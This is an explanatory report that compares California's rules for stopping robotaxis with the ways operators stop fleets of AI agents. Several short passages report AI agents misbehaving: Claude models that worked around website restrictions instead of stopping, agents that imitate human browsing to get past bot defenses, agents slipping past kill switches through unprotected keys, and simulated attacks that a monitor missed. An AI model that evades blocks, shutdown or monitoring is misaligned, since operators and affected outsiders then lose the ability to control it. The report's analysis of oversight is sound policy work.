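# Robotaxi stop requirements as a precedent for shutting down fleets of AI agents

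## Robotaxi fleets, AI agent fleets and the three kinds of stop

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself on public roads with no human driver inside. Passengers book rides through a phone app, and the company behind it runs hundreds or thousands of cars on the same driving software. The largest US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

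An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands) or an account with an online service. Companies run agents in large numbers too, often with nobody watching any particular one. Here, a unit is one vehicle or one running agent, and a fleet is all the units that one company, the operator, runs on shared software and infrastructure. When something goes wrong in a fleet, somebody has to stop one unit, some units or all of them, and needs both the right and the technical means to do so.

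Robotaxi operators already work under rules about who may stop their vehicles and how fast. These rules are a practical precedent for AI agents because people have written stop requirements for large automated fleets, tried them on real streets and learned some of what goes wrong. They don't bind anyone who runs software agents, or any court deciding a case about one. The experience is still useful because both kinds of fleet have far fewer people than units, and the units share software, so one mistake can appear in all of them at once. Other features carry over badly. An operator has to buy another thousand cars but can start another thousand agents in minutes. A halted car still takes up a lane, while a halted agent may leave a payment or a file transfer half finished.

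### Who regulates robotaxis

Much of the relevant experience comes from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate driving permits for testing and commercial deployment and can restrict or suspend them. Its rules apply to "the manufacturer", a term that also covers a company that installs driving technology in somebody else's car. Waymo is both the manufacturer in this sense and the operator.

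The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger business. The CPUC (2026) explained in a letter on a Waymo filing that it leaves safe operation on the road to the DMV, but that a company must hold the DMV's deployment permit before charging fares for rides without a safety driver. A company that loses the permit therefore no longer meets a condition for charging those fares. The CPUC also collects trip data, including "stoppage events", which the trade news site Electrek describes as cases where a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote intervention.

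At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. A recall for faulty driving software usually means that the company sends a corrected version to its cars. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the department to immediately suspend a permit for the vehicles whose automated driving system is under an open NHTSA recall.

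The DMV adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026, and described them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) as the most comprehensive in the nation. A hearing paper of the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the department first permitted driverless testing and deployment, in April 2018. Several of the duties about stopping took effect only on July 1, 2026, so they have been in use for about five months, and most of what is known about stopping robotaxis comes from the years before.

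### How a robotaxi fleet runs

Each car runs its own driving software. Onboard computers use data from cameras and other sensors to track nearby objects, plan a path, and steer and brake. The car does not need a distant person or data center for each of these decisions.

The cars in a fleet share the same software. Engineers test a release and then distribute it to the cars, and the California DMV requires manufacturers to certify that they will update the software when safety or a change in traffic law requires it. Improvements and flaws therefore both reach every car. A correlated failure is one in which many units fail together because they share software, a service or a situation. For example, the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 was a shared situation that left Waymo cars standing at dark traffic lights.

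A data link over mobile networks connects each car to its operator. For cars without a driver, the California DMV requires that the link carry the vehicle's location and status, that the manufacturer monitor it continuously over a redundant network, and that the manufacturer describe what happens if the link degrades or fails. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that they often design their cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" in that event. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not require the car to stop at the curb. In a separate provision, the DMV asks manufacturers to describe how a failing car will move away from active traffic lanes "to the extent practicable".

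The link connects the vehicles to an operations center. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) describes these centers from site visits and experience inside the industry. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, produced the study with industry partners. Staff watch dashboards for the whole fleet, talk to riders and respond to incidents. They also provide remote assistance, answering a vehicle's requests for help or guiding it when its software cannot resolve a situation.

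Remote assistance takes several forms. In an approval, the car transmits a set of options, such as two routes around a double-parked van, and a person picks one. In an input, the person supplies the answer, for instance by drawing the route, and the car's software still has to carry it out safely or decline. In a request, the person starts the exchange and tells the car to change its destination or stop. Developers told Rudin and colleagues that remote assistance so far happens while the car is stationary. A command to stop is the exception, since it has to reach a moving car. Requests also tend to fall outside the queue that matches waiting cars with free assistants, and a separate team may handle them. An operator can therefore have plenty of people answering its cars but few who can stop one.

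Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for roughly 43 cars. Their workload is unknown because all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

Some fleet work must be done in person. Depot staff charge, clean and repair the cars, and field crews travel to those that are stuck or damaged, since remote staff cannot tow a disabled car out of an intersection. Rudin and colleagues stress that a remote center complements these local teams and does not replace them.

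### The same parts in a fleet of AI agents

An agent is a program that sends a task to an AI model. The model returns a next step, such as a command to run or a page to open. The program carries out that step with one of its tools, adds the result to the record of the task and sends the record back to the model for the next one. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, the program hits a limit on time or spending, or a person ends it.

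One model on shared servers can handle requests from a thousand agents, while each agent keeps its own task and record. The agents often also share standing instructions and tools, and sometimes credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let a program into an account. An operator that switches to a new model version changes the behavior of the whole fleet, much as a robotaxi company does when it updates its driving software. An outage at the model's servers halts every agent that depends on them.

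| Job | In a robotaxi fleet | In an agent fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next move | Driving software on board | AI model, usually on a server |
| Acting on the world | Steering, brakes, motor | Browser, terminal, accounts |
| What all units share | Software release, maps | Model version, instructions, servers |
| Connection | Mobile data link | Network link to the model and tools |
| Limits on where a unit may go | Mapped service area, permit conditions | Credentials and permission settings |
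| Help from a person | Remote assistance | User or employee who approves steps |
| Repair and recovery | Depots and field crews | Engineers who revoke keys and undo changes |

The two cases in the first row are the least alike. A robotaxi can brake to a stop on its own when the link drops, because its driving software is on board. An agent that loses its model takes no further steps, but it won't move to a safe state unless its designers wrote that into the surrounding program. Anything it has already started, such as a scheduled job on a rented computer, keeps running. One company may also run the agents while another serves the model. If the operator runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no outside company can cut the agents off from it.

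### Koopman's six human roles

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares the people in such systems using six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely. Koopman uses robotaxis as the example but applies the scheme to essentially all "embodied" AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine.

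Koopman uses "operator" to mean a person who continuously controls some part of the machine's motion, as a driver does with a steering wheel, not the company that runs the fleet. A supervisor watches the automation and steps in unprompted, perhaps with only a red stop button. A decider answers specific questions from the system. A responder takes over and improvises when events no longer follow the plan, such as after a crash. Standby staff wait until they are needed for one of these jobs. Maintainers keep the equipment fit for use.

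For stopping, the important difference is that a supervisor has to notice trouble, while a decider relies on the machine to notice it. Waymo states that its remote assistants respond to requests from the driving system and do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles, which makes them deciders for most of their work. But Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed to call for help. In such a case no request arrives, so someone else who is paying attention has to initiate the stop, such as staff at the fleet dashboards, a passenger or a police officer.

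Koopman's scheme does not cover software agents, but its roles fit them fairly well. A user who must click "approve" before an agent deletes files is a decider. An employee who watches the agents' activity logs in real time for trouble is a supervisor, and an engineer who revokes a stolen key is a responder. An agent fleet with approval prompts but no one watching the logs has the same gap as a robotaxi fleet staffed only with deciders, because no one is looking for errors that the software fails to flag.

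Robotaxi companies and Koopman disagree about how much responsibility a decider carries. The companies say remote assistants only advise, and Waymo adds that its driving system can reject the advice. Koopman replies that the software would have no reason to ask for a human opinion that couldn't change what the car does, and that a person whose answer does change it owes the public some care in answering. Two incidents give Koopman some support. A remote assistant in San Francisco told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car drove into the intersection, which led to a mishap. Federal crash investigators later found that another Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. These cases show that a system able to reject bad advice sometimes follows it, though two cases are too few to show how often.

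### Local, partial and fleet-wide stops

A local stop halts one unit at the command of someone dealing with it, such as a passenger who wants to get out, a remote employee, or a firefighter standing in front of the car. The command can come over the data link or from someone at the car, but it takes effect on the unit itself. The California DMV requires manufacturers to have remote staff who can immobilize a car, allow an emergency official to move it, or move it as that official directs. If the car has an override system, police and firefighters must also be able to use it. For an AI agent, the equivalent is the user's stop button or an engineer's command that ends the program.

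A partial stop halts or excludes the units in one area, account, use or capability while the rest continue. The person who triggers it usually isn't targeting a particular car. An emergency official sends the operator an emergency geofencing message, an electronic notice to keep vehicles out of a given area, and the operator directs its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The stop takes effect at the operator's servers, which send the boundary to the cars. The DMV can also impose a partial stop through the permit, by requiring fewer cars, a smaller service area, shorter hours or the return of a human to the vehicle. Operators of AI agents can be more selective. They can suspend one customer's account, revoke one credential, or remove every agent's web browser but leave its other tools.

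A fleet-wide stop suspends all of an operator's units. The operator can decide to make one and carry it out from its own servers, by refusing new trips and bringing in the cars already on the road. The California DMV can also order one by suspending the manufacturer's deployment permit. The manufacturer must then stop running the affected vehicles in autonomous mode on public streets until the department has verified that the manufacturer has described how it addressed the deficiencies. The company's staff carry out the order using the company's own controls, so an ordered stop can be no faster or more complete than one the operator could have made voluntarily. The order applies only in California, because the permit covers only that state's roads.

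Running AI agents in the United States requires no comparable permit, so an official who wanted to halt an entire fleet would have no permit to suspend. Proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act would give officials the power to order a shutdown, but they would still have to send the order to the right company. The company running the agents can end their programs and revoke their keys, and the company serving the model can refuse their requests, but neither can necessarily stop everything the agents have started.

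## Stopping one vehicle or one agent on the spot

A firefighter who finds a driverless car in the middle of a fire scene needs it to stay still while people work around it, and then needs it out of the way. California's rules help with both. The firefighter can usually keep the car still without help, but moving it depends heavily on the company that runs it.

The main duties come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), or AB 1777, whose provisions on first responders took effect on July 1, 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), legislators were responding to public safety officials in San Francisco. The county's transportation authority had complained in January 2023 that robotaxis were blocking travel lanes for minutes to hours. The California DMV added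 matching conditions to its permit rules, and since July 1 a manufacturer must certify that it meets them when it applies for a deployment permit or for changes to an existing one.

### Reaching a person within 30 seconds

An officer can contact the company by telephone or through a two-way voice device in each car. The manufacturer must keep a dedicated telephone line open, free to public agencies, whenever one of its driverless cars is on a public road. AB 1777 requires enough staff that "calls are picked up within 30 seconds by a remote human operator". The voice device is for officials near the car, who must be able to reach a remote person "within 30 seconds after making a request through the device". Emergency dispatchers also count as officials, but they may be miles from the car, so the telephone is their practical option.

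Whoever answers must have "situational awareness", which AB 1777 does not define. For the telephone line, the legislature asked for awareness "of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", while the California DMV refers only to "the autonomous vehicle". A dispatcher with reports of several stalled cars would need to reach someone who meets the legislature's broader standard.

AB 1777 requires the remote employee to have the means to stop the car or move it "as directed by an emergency response official". The 30-second limit applies only to answering the official, and the law sets no deadline for the car to stop or move. It also doesn't explicitly require the employee to follow the official's direction. The California DMV was more explicit about heavy trucks, whose remote staff "shall comply with an officer’s commands" during a traffic stop or inspection. A robotaxi company has little reason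 to refuse a firefighter, so the missing deadline is probably the more serious gap.

### Using the manual override

The override lets someone physically present move the car, and it is the part of the rules that could work without the company's help. AB 1777 requires the manufacturer to train police and firefighters to use it, so that in an emergency they can "completely immobilize the vehicle or cause the vehicle to move as necessary".

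AB 1777's override duty covers only cars "equipped with an override system", so a car without one doesn't violate it. The California DMV left out this condition when it announced "access to manual vehicle override systems" as a requirement. The condition will matter more if companies introduce cars without a steering wheel or pedals, which the DMV allows if they meet federal safety standards or have an exemption. The override provision also names only law enforcement and firefighters. Ambulance crews can call the company, but AB 1777 gives them no express right to use the override.

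It also does not settle whether a company may require its own approval before the override works. If companies may, officers would again have to rely on a phone call.

### Waymo's procedure for disengaging and moving a car

The California DMV requires each manufacturer to publish a First Responder Interaction Plan, review it at least once a year and update it after incidents involving first responders. The plan must explain how to approach the car, tell whether it is in autonomous mode, cut its electrical power and get passengers out. It must also contain instructions that let first responders "act independently or in concert with remote operations support personnel" to get the car out of traffic. Because of the "or", a company can apparently meet this requirement with a procedure that always involves its staff.

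Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) sets out such a procedure for the company's Jaguar I-PACE cars. Waymo wrote it before the July 2026 duties took effect, so details may have changed. For an officer who wants to stop a car and then drive it away, the steps are roughly these:

1. Get the car to stop. If a police car comes up behind with its lights flashing, the Waymo car is designed to pull over when it finds a safe place and to remain there.
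2. Open a door. The car will not drive itself while any door is open. If the doors are locked, the officer can ask Waymo to unlock them remotely, or break a window if there is no time.
3. Keep a door open until the car is off, and put chocks against the wheels, because the car can still roll.
4. Call the hotline, or press one of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel. Despite their name, these buttons start a call to Waymo's staff and do not release the car.
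5. Give a name and agency, identify the car by its license plate or location, and ask the employee to authorize manual mode. The employee may ask for proof of identity.
6. Try to change gear. If the gears respond, the car is in manual mode and the officer can drive it.

An officer cannot use the gear selector, parking brake or power button until a Waymo employee authorizes manual mode, so the easiest way to keep the car still without Waymo's help is to open a door.

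| Task | What the officer can do alone | What Waymo's staff can add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a moving car | Follow it with lights flashing, if its sensors recognize them | Send a command to stop |
| Hold a stopped car | Open a door, chock the wheels | Confirm that it will stay stopped |
| Enter a locked car | Break a window | Unlock the doors |
| Turn the car off | Cut the 12-volt power cables | Authorize manual mode, so that the power button works |
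| Drive it away | Not possible | Authorize manual mode |
| Remove it without driving | Tow or drag it in an emergency, probably damaging the sensors | Send a roadside crew |

Waymo's authorization step is reasonable because without it, a thief or a drunk passenger could climb into the front seat and drive off. The DMV separately requires manufacturers to defend their cars against false control commands. But an officer who can't reach Waymo can't drive the car out of the way. The officer can still hold it in place, but that doesn't help if the car is blocking a fire engine.

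The employee who authorizes manual mode is usually not one of the remote assistants who respond to automated requests from the cars. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) describes three teams. Remote assistants pass first responders on to an event response team, which confirms that the car will remain stopped and explains how to take control. A roadside team travels to the scene and can move the car. The figure of about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide is therefore a poor measure of how many people can help an officer.

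Waymo has also put a code on the front side windows that officers can scan to reach the hotline. The company reports on its first responder page that it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person, at over 150 agencies. The training matters because the procedure is hard to guess, and an officer used to ordinary cars would probably reach for the gear selector first.

### The complaint about roadside assistance

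San Francisco officials argue that the city has been left to move stalled cars. At a March 2026 hearing on the December 2025 blackout, Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the city's Department of Emergency Management, described city responders as "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". She called this untenable because it could delay help for people in life-threatening situations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. On the night of the blackout, responders moved many of the cars themselves, and one of Carroll's staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Alan Wong, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, also told the hearing that "our first responders should not be AAA roadside assistance", according to Futurism.

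Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, accepted part of the criticism, telling the hearing that the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". Participants also discussed whether Waymo could use workers from companies such as DoorDash, a delivery service, to help stalled cars. Paid workers would then do the job instead of the police, but they would still have to get through the same traffic to reach the car.

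Waymo gave a much lower figure for how often responders moved its cars than Carroll's account suggests. In a filing with the CPUC, it reported knowing of two cars that first responders had disengaged and moved manually during the peak of the outage. Both accounts may be accurate. Waymo has to authorize manual mode, so it should have a good record of the cars that responders drove. It would have a poorer record of cars that they towed, pushed, or waved on after a long wait, and its count covers only the peak period. The number of disengagements also doesn't measure the burden on the city, because a police officer standing beside a stalled car is unavailable for other work even if the car eventually drives off by itself.

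The problem also occurs outside San Francisco and without blackouts. In early March 2026 a Waymo car froze across a street in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance driver reversed and took another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer eventually got in and drove the car out of the way. The manual procedure worked, but too late for the ambulance. On July 8, a week after California's new duties took effect, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison warned developers in a letter of "a disturbing trend" of driverless cars interfering with police, ambulances and fire trucks, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

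Better evidence should come from a new monthly report on "vehicle immobilizations". The California State Assembly describes these as stops in an active travel lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on site or remotely. For each one, the California DMV requires the manufacturer to record how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and who moved it, with "driven by first responder" as one option. Manufacturers had to start reporting 120 days after the rules took effect. These records could show how often police do the company's recovery work, although they won't include cases where an officer waits beside a car that later leaves unaided.

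### Who can stop an AI agent

An AI agent has no door to open, and the people who might want to stop it hold different controls.

The user who gave the agent its task often has a stop button in the app. Pressing it prevents further steps but may not undo one already taken, such as sending a payment or an email. The button is also of little use when nobody is watching. A company may start agents on a schedule, or have one program launch hundreds of them, with no user present the way a passenger is in a car.

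The company that deploys the agents has more control, including over jobs that an agent has left running on other machines. To stop a single agent, the company's engineers need to know which one is causing trouble and have a command that stops only that agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the features of 30 agent products, mostly from public information. It found no documented stop option for several products that act autonomously. For some business platforms, the documented options were to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. These products may still have a stop button that isn't documented, but an employee dealing with a misbehaving agent needs to know where it is. The DMV requires robotaxi companies to publish this kind of instruction.

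People outside the company can only cut off an agent's access to things they control. Someone whose email account an agent is using can change the password or cancel the agent's permission. The owner of a website can block an account or a range of network addresses. These measures don't require anyone's approval, whereas a police officer needs approval to drive a Waymo car. But the agent keeps running and may look for another way in. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, they had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

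### The EU's stop button and Microsoft's draft code

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers stop functions for "high-risk" AI systems, though companies don't have to comply yet. These systems include many used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

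The "safe state" in Article 14 is close to the minimal risk condition of a robotaxi. A car in a safe state is at least standing still, but what counts as safe for an agent depends on its task. An agent that has copied half of a customer database and deleted the originals may do more harm by stopping at once than by finishing the copy. Developers would have to decide in advance when the agent can stop safely and what it should undo, and Article 14 largely leaves those decisions to them.

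The stop-function requirement was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Even then, Article 14 will not cover many agents. An agent that writes software or books travel is not normally a high-risk system, so its developer would not have to build a stop button under this article.

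Microsoft has addressed the separate question of whether a model will comply with a shutdown. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026 requires the company's own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

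A robotaxi company handles this question by engineering. Waymo's cars do not drive with a door open, whatever the driving software was about to do. An agent's operator can get a similar guarantee by ending the program from outside, without the model's cooperation. A model's willingness to stop matters more where the outside control is incomplete, for example when the agent can start other programs or holds credentials that nobody has listed. It also matters when an outsider blocks the agent and only the model's own decision to give up can end the attempt promptly. Microsoft's draft states what the company intends for such cases, but there will be no evidence that it works until the company trains models on it and tests them.

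### What an affected outsider can do

Outsiders seem to have no recognized way to stop an agent, and only officials have one for a vehicle. AB 1777 gives police officers a number to call, a time limit for the response and a person who answers with the power to act. It gives no such number to a shopkeeper whose delivery entrance is blocked or a cyclist trapped by a car. They can call 911 and hope that a dispatcher contacts the company. They could also open an unlocked door, which would keep the car from moving but would not get it out of the way.

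Outsiders can lock an AI agent out of their own accounts and sites. In the EU, people can also complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that a company has infringed the AI Act. Neither option puts them in touch with someone who can halt the agent. They can write to the operator's support or security address, but no US law comparable to AB 1777 requires the operator to staff that address, reply within a set time, or give the person who replies a way to stop the agent.

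Such a law would also face the problem that agents can be harder to identify than robotaxis. A Waymo car has the company's name on its side and a license plate, and the hotline asks for the plate or location to find the vehicle. An agent working through a browser may look like an ordinary visitor. Staufer and colleagues found that some products are designed to imitate human browsing and get past websites' defenses against bots. A site owner who doesn't know that a visitor is an agent, or whose agent it is, doesn't know whom to call. A 30-second answering rule would help little until agents carried an identifier that the operator could match to a running program.

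The operator would then have to decide whose requests to obey. Waymo can ask an officer for proof of identity, and AB 1777 limits the emergency line to officials. But an agent could harm anyone with a website or an account, including competitors who would like to see it stopped. Robotaxi companies have some experience of a stop that anyone can use. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the hood would immobilize a driverless car, and they placed cones on cars around the city.

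## Clearing an area or shutting off one kind of use

A firefighter can hold one driverless car in place by opening its door, but that doesn't stop the next one coming down the street. The cars don't always keep away on their own. Axios reported that the July letter from the head of NHTSA cited cars that drove into active emergency scenes and cars that failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Since July 1, 2026, AB 1777 has let California officials deal with all of an operator's cars at once by sending the company an emergency geofencing message.

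### Sending an emergency geofencing message

The May 2024 text of the California Legislature's bill *Autonomous vehicles* (2024) lets any "emergency response official" send a message. That term includes emergency dispatchers, traffic control officers and first responders. The sender identifies the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or another customary description, and can use any commonly available means of communication. The message must concern a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The legislature amended the bill again before passing it, so the final definitions may differ in detail.

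The message also gives an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the official can extend it later.

An official may not be able to start sending messages on the night of a fire. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the final text of its deployment rules, gives a company 30 business days (about six weeks) to set up access for an official who requests it. The official needs a separate arrangement with each robotaxi company in the city. An agency that hasn't asked in advance may have only the emergency telephone line, which companies must answer within 30 seconds.

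### What has to happen within two minutes

Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid an identified area". The company meets this deadline by sending the instruction, and there is no deadline for the cars to act on it.

Suppose a message arrives at 9:00 and the company sends the new boundary to its cars just before 9:02. A car half a mile inside the area, moving through traffic at 10 miles per hour, needs another three minutes to get out, so it leaves at about 9:05. The company has complied, and it would still have complied if the car had been stuck behind a fire engine and stayed in the area all night.

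This problem arose in San Francisco three days after the power took effect. Roughly a dozen Waymo cars sat near the Golden Gate Bridge for hours after the Fourth of July fireworks, according to the website Live in the Future, and some ran out of battery. An instruction to leave would not have helped, because the surrounding streets were full. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state's transportation secretary for statewide standards on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

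A firefighter might prefer that a car already among the fire hoses stay where it is, because it would have to drive past them to get out. The geofencing message offers only "leave or avoid", so the firefighter would have to stop that car individually.

### How the definition of an avoidance area changed

The California DMV's first draft of the rules, published in April 2025, seems to have gone further than the final version. The department's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* reports comments that the draft's definition of an "avoidance area" created requirements beyond those in AB 1777. The department agreed and changed the definition so that the manufacturer "must issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. It also aligned its definitions of "emergency" and "emergency geofencing message" with the statute. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* kept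 all three changes.

The department attributes the comments to "stakeholders" without naming them. Vehicle and technology manufacturers, consumer advocates and local transportation agencies all attended its public hearing. Robotaxi companies had the most to gain from the change, since a company can always send an instruction on time but can't control the traffic. The commenters also had a fair legal point, because the legislature had already chosen the wording. But the change leaves no one with a duty to empty the area by any particular time, and the two-minute rule doesn't require the company to tell the official which cars are still inside.

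When the California DMV announced the rules in April 2026, it said that any car already in the zone "must exit", no others may enter, and violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The two-minute rule itself is less strict. The department could still act against a company whose cars kept appearing at fires, because it can restrict a permit over an unreasonable safety risk. But it would have to establish that risk, which is harder than showing that the company missed a deadline.

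### Geofences since July 2026

No emergency geofencing message seems to have made the news in the first five months, so there is little public evidence of how well the system works in a real emergency.

The nearest case is a planned restriction. For Fleet Week, a naval celebration in October, San Francisco transit officials kept Waymo away from much of the waterfront. The company could not pick up or drop off passengers north of Lombard Street in the Marina district or north of Francisco Street near the Wharf, and much of the Embarcadero was off limits, reported Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*. Officials said they had drawn on "lessons learned" from July 4, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*

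Officials announced these limits days ahead, so they don't test whether a company can act on an unexpected message in two minutes. They may still be better for preventing gridlock, because they keep cars out before the streets fill up. Speed matters more in unexpected emergencies, and officials outside California worry about it too. Austin officials want faster geofencing during emergencies, the Austin Chronicle reported.

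### Restricting part of a fleet through the permit

A geofencing message deals with one emergency. If the same failure keeps happening, the DMV can restrict the company's permit. It can limit the fleet's size, area and hours, require a human in the car again, or rule out certain road types, speeds or weather conditions.

The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the department must provide within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

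The department restricted Waymo in this way on November 11, 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and said similar incidents had occurred on May 18. Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

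Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on surface streets. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV placed the restriction on the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits. California has a separate permit for testing with a human driver, so Waymo could apparently still test a fix on the freeways with someone at the wheel.

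This case shows why a regulator might prefer a restriction to a full suspension. A suspension would have removed Waymo from every street in California, although the DMV's finding concerned freeways, and would have left many more passengers without a ride. A regulator that can only suspend may wait for a worse incident before acting. Even with the narrower option, the DMV took six days after the Burlingame incident to impose the restriction, so this power cannot replace a message that an official can send during an emergency.

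The argument against partial restrictions is that they can let a problem continue. More than five months passed between the May incidents and those in November. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV acted "despite corrective actions and restrictions put in place" earlier. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety.

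In November Waymo itself extended the halt to its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), where California could not have ordered it.

### Partial stops for AI agents

The operator of an agent fleet can choose among many more kinds of partial stop, because it can block an agent wherever the agent needs something from another system. In the table below, a session is one continuous run of work, such as a conversation with a customer.

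| What the operator stops | How | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Refuse a single call to the model or a tool | The agent, which may try again |
| One session | Pause or end that run of work | The agent's other sessions |
| One agent | Block its identity | Jobs it has started on other machines |
| One account | Suspend a customer's or team's access | Agents that the same people run under another account |
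| One tool | Withdraw it from every agent | Other tools that can do the same job |
| One class of use | Filter requests by content or purpose | Requests that the filter misjudges |

Withdrawing a tool, such as the browser, is the closest equivalent to the freeway ban. Blocking one kind of use is harder, because allowed and blocked uses can involve the same tools and similar commands. For example, a company might want its agents to keep writing software but stop probing other people's systems for weaknesses.

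Some companies now sell partial stops. MuleSoft, a Salesforce business whose software connects companies' computer systems, offers Agent Kill Switch. It works at a gateway, or checkpoint, between a company's agents and the AI models and services they use. MuleSoft says an operator can halt a single request, a session or an individual agent without stopping everything else. In an emergency, the operator can halt an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

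Another MuleSoft announcement, with general release planned for the third quarter of 2026, describes the levels slightly differently. The operator can pause one session "with its state intact", freeze one type of agent, or refuse all requests from the fleet. Keeping the state preserves the agent's record of its task, so a person can check what it had done and perhaps let it continue. Freezing a type is useful when all agents of that type share faulty instructions, because stopping them one at a time would take too long.

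MuleSoft also claims that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". But according to its documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and customers must apply it to each "model proxy", or entry point to a model, that they want to protect. An agent that used an unprotected entry point, or a developer's personal key that bypassed the gateway, would presumably keep running.

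ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, has an automatic kill switch for agents that start whenever a record, such as a customer complaint, meets some condition. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* explains that a badly written condition can make an agent process the same record five or more times a day, across dozens of records, at the customer's expense. When the repeats pass a daily threshold, the software disables the agent. It counts repeats and doesn't need to judge whether the agent is doing harm. But disabling the agent may also end its useful work on other records.

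### Labels in place of a map

Officials and robotaxi companies can both use a street map to specify which cars a stop covers. A firefighter can name an intersection without knowing anything about Waymo's software, and each car tracks its own location. AI agents have no comparable location, because where an agent's server is reveals little about what the agent is doing, and one agent may be working in several accounts at once. A partial stop therefore has to specify the agents it covers in another way, such as by identity, account, credential, tool or purpose.

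MuleSoft says its kill switch can be precise because every agent already carries a verified identity, which the gateway preserves when one agent hands work to another. Without that, an operator could stop the first agent and miss the others it had started.

An identity shows which agent is acting but not whether it is misbehaving. A test of Anthropic's monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, suggests that labels based on behavior are less dependable. Axios reported that in ten trials of each of 40 simulated attacks, the system never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. The designers created these attacks for the test, so ordinary misuse may be easier to spot. Still, a stop that covered only the agents flagged by such a monitor would miss many of the agents it was meant to stop.

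The freeway ban avoided a similar difficulty. The DMV's main concern was construction zones, but an order to stay out of them would have depended on the cars recognizing them, which they had failed to do. A freeway ban is cruder, since it covers many miles with no roadwork and leaves out construction on city streets. But freeways are already on the map, so a car can obey without recognizing anything new. Whether or not the department reasoned this way, an agent operator can also define a restriction in terms that don't depend on the faulty judgment.

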